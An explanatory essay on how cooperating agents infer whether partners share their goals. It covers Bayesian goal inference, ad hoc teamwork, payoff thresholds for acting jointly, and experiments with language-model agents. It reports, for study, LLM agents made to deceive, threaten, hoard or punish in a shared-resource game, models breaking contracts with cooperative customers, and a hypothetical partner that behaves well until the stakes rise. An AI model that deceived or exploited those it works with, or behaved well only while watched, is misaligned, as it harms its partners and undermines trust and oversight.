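A can use Bayes' rule to find the most probable of its hypotheses, but even that one may fit B's behaviour badly. Suppose B has dropped a key and is walking back and forth to look for it. A considers only two goals, the well, which lies clockwise, and the bridge, which lies anticlockwise. It assumes that B steps towards its goal 80 per cent of the time. In 100 steps, B takes 52 clockwise and 48 anticlockwise. Each extra clockwise step favours the well by 4 to 1, so the four extra steps favour it by 256 to 1. If A started with even odds,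 it is now more than 99 per cent sure that B is heading for the well. But if B were heading for the well, it should have taken about 80 clockwise steps, give or take 4 or so. A favours the well only because the bridge, the one alternative it considered, fits B's steps even worse.

Albrecht and Ramamoorthy (2019), in *Are You Doing What I Think You Are Doing?*, developed a test that an agent can use to check whether its partner's behaviour could plausibly have come from a single model of that partner. At each step, the algorithm records the partner's action and draws a random action from the model's prediction. This produces a real history and a simulated one, and the algorithm scores how well each fits the model. It then simulates many more histories to learn how much such scores differ by chance. If the real and simulated scores differ by more than chance would usually produce, the agent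 rejects the model. It can then build another model or fall back on a plan that limits its worst possible loss.

The user has to choose how to score a history. A score that only counted how often B stepped clockwise would miss an error in the order of the steps, so the algorithm combines several scores. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy report that the test is highly accurate and needs little computation, but they treat a rejection as one piece of evidence to weigh with others. They also note that the test is passive. It doesn't steer the partner into situations where the model might fail, so A still has to look for those. Because the test checks predictions of behaviour, a model with the wrong goal will pass as long as that goal calls for the same actions as the partner's real one.

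A can rely on Bayes' rule to find the right hypothesis in the long run if three conditions hold. A must consider that hypothesis and give it a prior above zero. The hypothesis must make different predictions from its rivals, and situations where the predictions differ must keep coming up. In the dropped-key example, the first condition fails.

*Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (2015) describes a particularly bad result of having the wrong list. A *type* is a complete rule for how a partner acts, and a list of types is *critical* if it can lead the agent into an endless loop in which it wrongly believes it is doing what the task requires. In one example, the agent has to choose the same action as its partner, and its only hypothesis is that the partner goes right, left, right, left. If the partner goes left, right, left, right, the agent will be wrong every time. It has no other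 hypothesis to shift its belief to, but a test of the model would expose the error within a few rounds. The weak agent that stops beside its partner at cell 15 is in a similar loop, because it believes it has arrived and so has no reason to move.

A partner may also change its goal after A has correctly identified it. An agent that is 0.999 sure of the old goal will need a lot of evidence to notice. In the simulations in *Interactive inference*, an agent therefore starts each trial with at most 0.7 confidence in either joint goal, however sure it was at the end of the last one. When the researchers switched one agent's goal, the pair usually needed only one or a few trials to agree again. The drawback is that the agent forgets good evidence. A hunter with the same limit would never begin a day confident enough to hunt stag in Aumann's game, even with a partner who had joined her a hundred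 times.

### Estimating γ

Kaufmann and colleagues' agents never revise γ, the parameter for how far the two agents have given up their private goals. An untested proposal is to let each agent estimate it. The model would first need separate parameters for the agent's own goals and its partner's, so that an agent could commit to the shared target without assuming that its partner had done so. The agent would then estimate its partner's γ by raising the probability of the values that best predicted what it observed.

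The weak agent that stands beside its partner at cell 15 believes that both are at 30. In the same position, a weak agent that started with a probability of 0.7 that its partner's γ was 1 and 0.3 that it was 0 should give cell 30 a probability of 0.85 and cell 15 0.15, because a partner with γ = 0 goes to either target equally often. Seeing the partner stand still can't change these probabilities, but the chemical signal can. The weak agent's sensor responds 5 per cent of the time near cell 30. If it responds 1 per cent of the time at cell 15, the chance of 60 steps without a signal is about 0.05 at cell 30 and 0.55 at cell 15.

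After 60 silent steps, the agent should give cell 15 a probability of 0.68 and lower the probability that its partner's γ is 1 from 0.7 to 0.27. It would then have reason to search elsewhere. If γ were fixed at 1, its partner model would still put both of them at 30.

Estimating γ would not remove the other difficulties. The agent would still have to know its partner's private target in advance. It would also struggle to tell high values of γ apart, because the model makes a partner very unlikely to stay at its private target even when γ is 0.5 (a 0.6 per cent chance at each step, compared with 0.004 per cent when γ is 1). And a partner could behave as if its γ were 1 for as long as that suited it.

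### How well language models read their partners

Developers now build teams of agents from large language models, and two studies from 2026 examined how well such agents understand each other. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CollabSim*, gave agents four tasks that researchers had originally designed for people. In DayTrader, each agent invests money privately or in a group fund. In Hidden Profile, agents have to choose a candidate, but each knows different facts. In Shape Factory, they trade shapes to complete orders. In the Map Task, one agent describes a route and another draws it. Chen and colleagues tested four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet. After every action, they asked each agent about the state of the task, what its partners were trying to do, and what it planned to do itself. They then measured how similar the agents' answers were, with 1 meaning identical:

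| | Partners' intentions | Own plan | State of the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Map Task** | 0.787 | 0.764 | 0.840 |
| **Shape Factory** | 0.855 | 0.868 | 0.881 |
| **Hidden Profile** | 0.856 | 0.889 | 0.912 |
| **DayTrader** | 0.889 | 0.902 | 0.893 |

The answers about partners' intentions were the least similar in three of the four tasks. Chen and colleagues conclude that agents find it hardest to agree about what their partners intend, especially when each has private information. But similarity doesn't measure accuracy, because two agents can give the same wrong answer. In the Map Task, the correct answers also differ, since one agent's partner is trying to draw a route and the other's is trying to describe one. The differences in similarity are also sometimes tiny, as in DayTrader.

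Agreement doesn't always mean cooperation either. In DayTrader, the agents' answers became more similar as the groups grew but, judging by the logs, they seem to have converged on private investment because they feared that others would exploit them. In one failed run, an agent correctly noted that the others were putting their own investments first. These agents could tell from their partners' behaviour that the assumption of shared goals was false.

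Szlatincsán, Ziliotto and colleagues (2026), in *Observe, Share, or Predict?*, measured accuracy directly. A simulated robot and a simulated human, both controlled by language models, did household tasks such as moving plates to the kitchen but could not talk to each other. The researchers varied whether an agent could see what its partner was doing when they were in the same room, whether the two pooled what they knew about objects when they met, and whether each had to predict its partner's next action before choosing its own. They tried all eight combinations with four models, on 1,000 tasks each.

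Seeing the partner reduced unnecessary work for every model. With DeepSeek V3.2, for example, unnecessary work fell from 38.2 to 28.1 per cent of actions when the agents had no other help. Having to predict the partner lowered the success rate in 15 of 16 comparisons, by between 2.1 and 7.1 percentage points. In the other comparison, the weakest model's success rate rose by 1.9 points, a difference small enough to be chance.

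The predictions were often wrong. Even the best model named the right type of next action, such as picking something up, only about 35 per cent of the time. Its score rose to about 55 per cent when the researchers also accepted the action the partner was already performing, so part of the higher score came from recognising the current action rather than predicting the next one. When the researchers gave the Llama models complete information about the house and its contents, the better of the two still got the type of action wrong more than half the time.

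Szlatincsán and colleagues think that agents may commit to a prediction too early and leave a job undone because they expect their partner to do it. The researchers didn't test this explanation directly. The instruction to predict also came with a longer prompt and a description of the partner's abilities, either of which could have affected the results. Stronger models than the four tested already exist and might predict better.

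Both agents in the experiment received the same task and neither had a private one, so the experiment tested whether they knew each other's next action, not each other's goal. The assumption that they shared a goal was true in every run, but agents that acted on it still could not predict each other reliably. A wrong prediction is therefore poor evidence that a partner has a different goal, at least for observers like these. Szlatincsán and colleagues recommend that household robots treat any prediction about a person as a hypothesis and confirm it by observation before acting on it.

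## What a wrong assumption costs

An agent often has to choose between working with its partner and working alone before it knows what the partner wants. It may rely on a partner that has different goals, or pass up one that would have helped. How confident it needs to be that they share goals depends on how bad each mistake would be.

### The threshold for acting together

Suppose joint action pays *v* if the partner shares the agent's goal and *l* if it doesn't, while a safe option pays *s* either way. *v* is the highest of the three payoffs and *l* the lowest. By relying on its partner, the agent then gains *v* − *s* if they share the goal and loses *s* − *l* if they don't. If *p* is its probability that they do, the earlier rule for relying on a partner favours joint action when

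*p* > (*s* − *l*) / (*v* − *l*)

Suppose the bucket at the well takes two people to lift, and a full bucket is worth 10 to A. If B doesn't come, A gets nothing. A could instead collect rainwater worth 4, whatever B does. A should go to the well if the probability that B is heading there is above 0.4.

In the same example, if *p* is 0.7 and A goes to the well without checking, it loses 4 in three cases out of ten, or 1.2 on average, compared with an agent that always knows where B is going. A should therefore check only if doing so reduces its payoff by no more than 1.2. Checking is worth most at the threshold, where it would prevent an average loss of 2.4, and is worth only 0.04 when *p* is 0.99.

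Mistakes also do less harm if the agent can undo them. If A could give up on B and still collect rainwater worth 3, *l* would be 3 and the threshold would fall to 1/7.

This version of the rule assumes that the safe option has the same payoff whatever the partner wants. In Aumann's Stag Hunt, hunting hare yields 8 instead of 7 when the other hunter goes after the stag, which raises the threshold from 7/9 to 7/8.

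### Ad hoc teamwork and the single reward

Computer scientists who study *ad hoc teamwork* try to build agents that can cooperate with partners they have never met, without first agreeing on roles or training together. Researchers have mostly made sure that these partners share the agent's goal. Without that guarantee, the agent would seem to need a threshold like this one.

*A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues, 2022) lists collaboration among the assumptions that define ad hoc teamwork. Partners may have their own objectives and even quite different rewards, but these must not conflict with the common task. One example is a football match between strangers in which a player dribbles forward when his team would normally want a pass. By definition he is still trying to help the team, so his teammates never have to ask whether he is playing for himself. In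 *zero-shot coordination*, a special case of ad hoc teamwork, every agent receives exactly the same reward.

An agent tested only in this way is never penalized for assuming a shared goal. It can score well by learning to work with fast, slow and clumsy partners, but the tests don't show whether it would notice a partner with a different goal. Mirsky and colleagues pointed to part of this gap in 2022, noting that researchers had developed a way to generate varied training partners but had not evaluated it with partners whose objectives might not fully match the agent's.

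### Partners whose goals may not overlap

In *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals*, Taylor-Davies, Bramley and Lucas (2026) tested agents with partners that might not share their goals. They call a goal worthwhile if the agent wants it and can either achieve it alone or count on a partner that wants it too. The partner shares all of the agent's goals in the *full-overlap* scenario, some of them in *partial overlap*, and none in *no overlap*. The agent doesn't know which scenario it is in, but it sees a noisy cue to its partner's goals.

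The experiments used two tasks. In *cooperative reaching*, two agents move around a grid and can earn a reward by standing on the same corner tile. Each corner is worth 1 or 0, and its value can differ between the agents. An agent can also go to the centre tile alone and earn 0.2. An agent that steps on any of these tiles cannot move again, so it can't correct a bad choice. In *level-based foraging*, the agents collect apples, oranges and plums. Each agent wants only some kinds of fruit, and some fruit takes two agents to pick.

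Taylor-Davies and colleagues' method, GRILL, learns in two stages. It first learns how to carry out each goal from recordings of simple pre-programmed agents, in which the goals aren't labelled. It then learns by trial and reward which goal to pursue in each situation. The stages are separate because the way to an apple is the same for every agent, but whether it is worth going there depends on both agents' goals. A variant, GRILL-M, also learns to predict the partner's next action and uses what it has learned when choosing a goal.

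Taylor-Davies and colleagues compared these with three other methods. PPO is a general-purpose learning algorithm that does not treat partners specially, while LIAM and OMG both learn a model of the partner. The researchers trained each method 20 times on each task and tested every trained agent on 1,000 episodes per scenario.

In cooperative reaching, all the methods earned about as much as an "oracle", a program that knew every agent's goals, when goals overlapped at least partly. They did considerably worse without overlap, because they sometimes walked to a corner where their partner had no reason to join them. PPO chose the correct tile, in the centre, less than 30 per cent of the time.

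The methods differed more in foraging, where GRILL and GRILL-M earned far more than the others in every scenario. The other three tried to pick fruit that had no value to them and valuable fruit that they couldn't pick without help. GRILL pursued worthwhile goals more than 90 per cent of the time.

The agents also made the opposite mistake, sometimes settling for something they could get alone when a partner did share a goal. This happened with all the methods in cooperative reaching. In foraging, it happened slightly more often with GRILL than with the three methods it outperformed, so GRILL's caution with unsuitable partners may have made it miss some chances to cooperate with suitable ones.

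Learning to predict the partner's actions helped most when the agent had little other information about its goals. In foraging, GRILL-M's average return was 5.5 per cent higher than GRILL's when the cue was clear, 95.2 per cent higher when it was very noisy, and 142.6 per cent higher when there was no cue. This is good evidence for treating a shared goal as a hypothesis, because an agent that nobody has told about its partner's goals can make up for much of this by watching what the partner does. (Unlike Szlatincsán and colleagues' household agents, which did worse when they had to predict their partners, GRILL-M had millions of practice steps and didn't have to act on any single guess.)

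### Which futile attempts were reasonable

Some of the futile attempts may have been worth making. In cooperative reaching, *v* is 1, *s* is 0.2 and *l* is 0, so the threshold is 0.2. An agent that puts the chance that its partner shares its goal at one in four should therefore go to the corner, even though three out of four such attempts will fail.

This simplifies by assuming that a partner that wants a corner will certainly go there. If the partner wants two corners and picks one at random, going to either yields only 0.5 on average when the goal is shared, and the threshold rises to 0.4.

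Uncertainty also can't justify most of PPO's mistakes. At the standard setting, the cue for each corner is 1 if the partner wants it and 0 if it doesn't, plus random noise with a variance of 0.05. If the agent starts out thinking that its partner is equally likely to want a corner or not, then by Bayes' rule it should gamble on that corner when the cue is above 0.43. The cue for an unwanted corner is that high only about 3 per cent of the time. With a variance of 1, the agent should gamble on an unwanted corner about 81 per cent of the time, but the researchers tried that much noise only in foraging.

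PPO behaved more like an agent that couldn't infer its partner's goals. Such an agent should always pursue a joint goal if more than a fifth of its partners share one. Taylor-Davies and colleagues measured how much more often each method pursued joint goals when the agents' goals fully overlapped than when they didn't overlap at all. In cooperative reaching, PPO showed the smallest difference.

### Limiting the risk instead of averaging it

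The threshold is based on average payoffs, so a large enough gain can justify a small risk of disaster. Suppose two warehouse robots gain 10 by crossing an aisle together if both drive carefully, lose 100 if one is reckless and they crash, and gain nothing by waiting. The threshold is 100/110, or about 0.91. A robot that is 95 per cent sure its partner will drive carefully should cross, although it will crash one time in 20.

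*Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Zorzi, Castellini and colleagues, 2025) presents an algorithm that lets the user specify which risks the agent must avoid, such as collisions, and the level of confidence required that it will avoid them. The algorithm uses recordings of earlier interactions to make a cautious estimate of how well each candidate policy would meet these requirements. It then chooses the most rewarding policy that passes, or returns "no solution" if none does.

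When a mistake would be intolerable or would mostly harm someone else, this rule is better than the threshold. But its guarantee holds only if partners keep behaving as they did in the recordings, whatever the agent does. If a partner behaves well only until the stakes are high enough, it would pass the test and the guarantee would then fail.

### One uncooperative agent among four

A wrong assumption can do more harm in a group, because one member can use up what the others were counting on. Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues (2025) studied this in *The Subtle Art of Defection* with four language-model agents that share a resource, such as the fish in a lake. The agents play up to 12 rounds, and in each round they talk and then decide how much to take. If they take too much in total, the resource runs out.

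The researchers had one agent follow an uncooperative plan and separately tested six kinds of behaviour: greed, deception, threats, punishing others, grabbing resources first, and panic buying. Another language model wrote five candidate plans, discarded any that broke the rules, picked the most effective and revised it after every round.

With GPT-5-mini, groups of four cooperative agents always made the resource last all 12 rounds, and each agent collected 120 units on average. With one uncooperative agent, the resource lasted in 20 per cent of groups, and the average fell to 55 units. With GPT-4.1-mini, the share of groups in which the resource lasted fell from 100 per cent to zero.

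Kulshreshtha and colleagues describe cooperative groups as perfectly stable, but this was true only of the two GPT models. With the other four, groups often exhausted the resource even when nobody was trying to exploit it. Subtracting the average survival times from 12 separates the two kinds of loss:

| | Rounds lost when all four cooperate | Further rounds lost with one uncooperative agent |
|---|---|---|
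| **GPT-5-mini** | 0 | 6.0 |
| **GPT-4.1-mini** | 0 | 6.8 |
| **Llama 3.1 405B** | 2.0 | 6.5 |
| **Llama 3.3 70B** | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| **Mistral Large** | 5.3 | 2.1 |
| **Mistral 7B** | 11.0 | 0 |

Poor management accounts for all of Mistral 7B's losses and none of GPT-5-mini's. Mistral 7B's groups lost nothing to a defector, but they lasted only one round even without one, so this doesn't show that they could withstand defection.

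Groups collapsed fastest when the uncooperative agent was greedy or grabbed resources first. They lasted longer with a punisher, which took too much only after another agent had done so, or with a deceiver. Greed didn't necessarily benefit the greedy agent, either. One greedy plan would have given its agent 145 units over seven rounds, compared with the 120 a member of a stable group gets over 12, but groups with a greedy agent generally collapsed long before the seventh round.

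### How often to expect such a partner

The researchers made one agent uncooperative on purpose, so their results show how much damage such a partner does, but not how likely an agent is to meet one. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) gives some idea of how much that likelihood depends on the model. Groups of identical agents decided how many of their 20 tokens to contribute, with no manager and no communication. Claude cooperated 100 per cent of the time, DeepSeek 64 per cent, Grok 16 per cent and Qwen never. If these rates carried over to a new partner, DeepSeek's would be well above the threshold of 0.2 in cooperative reaching but well below the threshold of 7/8 in the Stag Hunt.

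A partner that shares one's goals in one setting may not share them in another, because a model can treat strangers differently from copies of itself and can change its behaviour when the incentives change. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, acting as suppliers, broke their contracts with a cooperative customer in up to 42 per cent of games.

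A group can also reduce the harm from a wrong assumption by leaving itself some slack. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026), language-model agents had to contribute enough between them to avoid a collective loss. When each agent contributed exactly its fair share, the whole group often failed if one partner stopped contributing in the last round. Groups that contributed more than they needed to could absorb the shortfall. In the threshold, contributing extra lowers *v* a little and raises *l* a lot.

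### Partners that share the goal and still fail

Some of the losses in the Llama and Mistral groups had nothing to do with private goals. *The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) studied losses of this kind by giving two agents the same goal, which was to find a way through a six-by-six maze. Each agent had a map with about half the cells hidden, but the two maps together showed the whole maze. The agents could talk freely and had to agree on each move.

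The researchers tested 32 models, pairing each with a copy of itself 100 times. They also gave a single agent both incomplete maps to check whether it could solve the maze alone. A pair scored 1 for reaching the end and usually a fraction for getting part of the way. Almost every model did reliably worse in a pair than alone. Pairs of GPT-5 agents scored 0.99 on average, but pairs of GPT-4.1 mini agents scored 0.39 and reached the end 1 per cent of the time.

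Many pairs never established what their words meant. In one run, a Grok 3 agent gave positions as row and column, and its partner read them as column and row. Neither noticed at first, because the maze's start (1,1) and end (5,5) are the same in either order. An observer could think that an agent making this mistake had a different goal. Pairs of Claude Sonnet 4 agents sometimes kept asking each other to confirm the last move instead of proposing the next one.

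A clear opening message helped a great deal. When o3, a strong model, spoke first in a conversation with GPT-4.1 mini, the pair scored 0.77, against 0.62 when GPT-4.1 mini did. In its opening message, o3 explained its coordinates, shared its map and asked for the missing information. Even when another copy of the weaker model replaced o3 after that message, the pair did much better than two weak models. Bringing o3 in later helped less.

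The size of the gap is uncertain. The instructions told the agents that the game was timed and to hurry, which may have discouraged careful explanations. The grading also marked some sound approaches as failures, such as splitting up to explore. But later studies found similar losses in programming. In *CooperBench* (2026), pairs of coding agents had a success rate 30 per cent lower on average than one agent doing both jobs. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026) gave agents requirements that were hard to reconcile and tests to check their code. A single agent that saw both requirements met them in 98 per cent of cases, compared with 38 per cent for two agents working in parallel, each of which saw only its own.

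### Telling the two kinds of loss apart

The threshold needs a correction if partners can fail in spite of a shared goal. Let *q* be the probability that such partners succeed, and suppose that any failed attempt pays *l*. Joint action is then better than the safe option when

*p* > (1 / *q*) × (*s* − *l*) / (*v* − *l*)

Suppose the mazes had the same payoffs as cooperative reaching, so that the uncorrected threshold was 20 per cent. Pairs of GPT-5 agents reached the end 97 per cent of the time, so an agent would need to be only 21 per cent sure that its partner shared its goal before working with it. GPT-4.1 pairs succeeded 23 per cent of the time, which raises the threshold to 87 per cent. GPT-4.1 mini pairs succeeded 1 per cent of the time, so an agent should work alone even if it is certain that its partner shares its goal.

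*q* also determines how much a failure should lower an agent's confidence that its partner shares its goal. Suppose the agent gives a shared goal a probability of 0.7, and then a joint attempt fails that could succeed only if the goal was shared. If *q* is 0.97, the agent should lower the probability to 0.07. If *q* is 0.23, it should lower it only to 0.64, because clumsy partners usually fail even when they share the goal.

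The agent can also change the conditions and try again. Better communication should improve poor coordination, as it did when o3 spoke first. In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination*, a single hand-off from one agent to the other recovered much of the lost performance. More communication is unlikely to make a partner give up a private goal, and it gives a deceptive partner more chances to mislead.

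Another test is to make the task easier. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, agents kept breaking contracts even when the researchers made the terms much easier to meet, so difficulty could not explain the breaches. But a partner that breaks an agreement may not have meant to. In a preliminary analysis of the agents' reasoning, only 55.6 per cent of suppliers' breaches were deliberate, compared with 93.6 per cent of customers'.

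An agent that mistakes poor coordination for a private goal can turn a small error into a much larger loss. The panic buyer in Kulshreshtha and colleagues' experiment takes too much because it fears that others will, much as the investors in *CollabSim* kept their money out of the group fund. In one plan, the punisher cooperates for six rounds and then, after another agent takes 15 units instead of the permitted 8, takes 40 units in every remaining round. The punisher would empty the lake even if the other agent had only miscounted.
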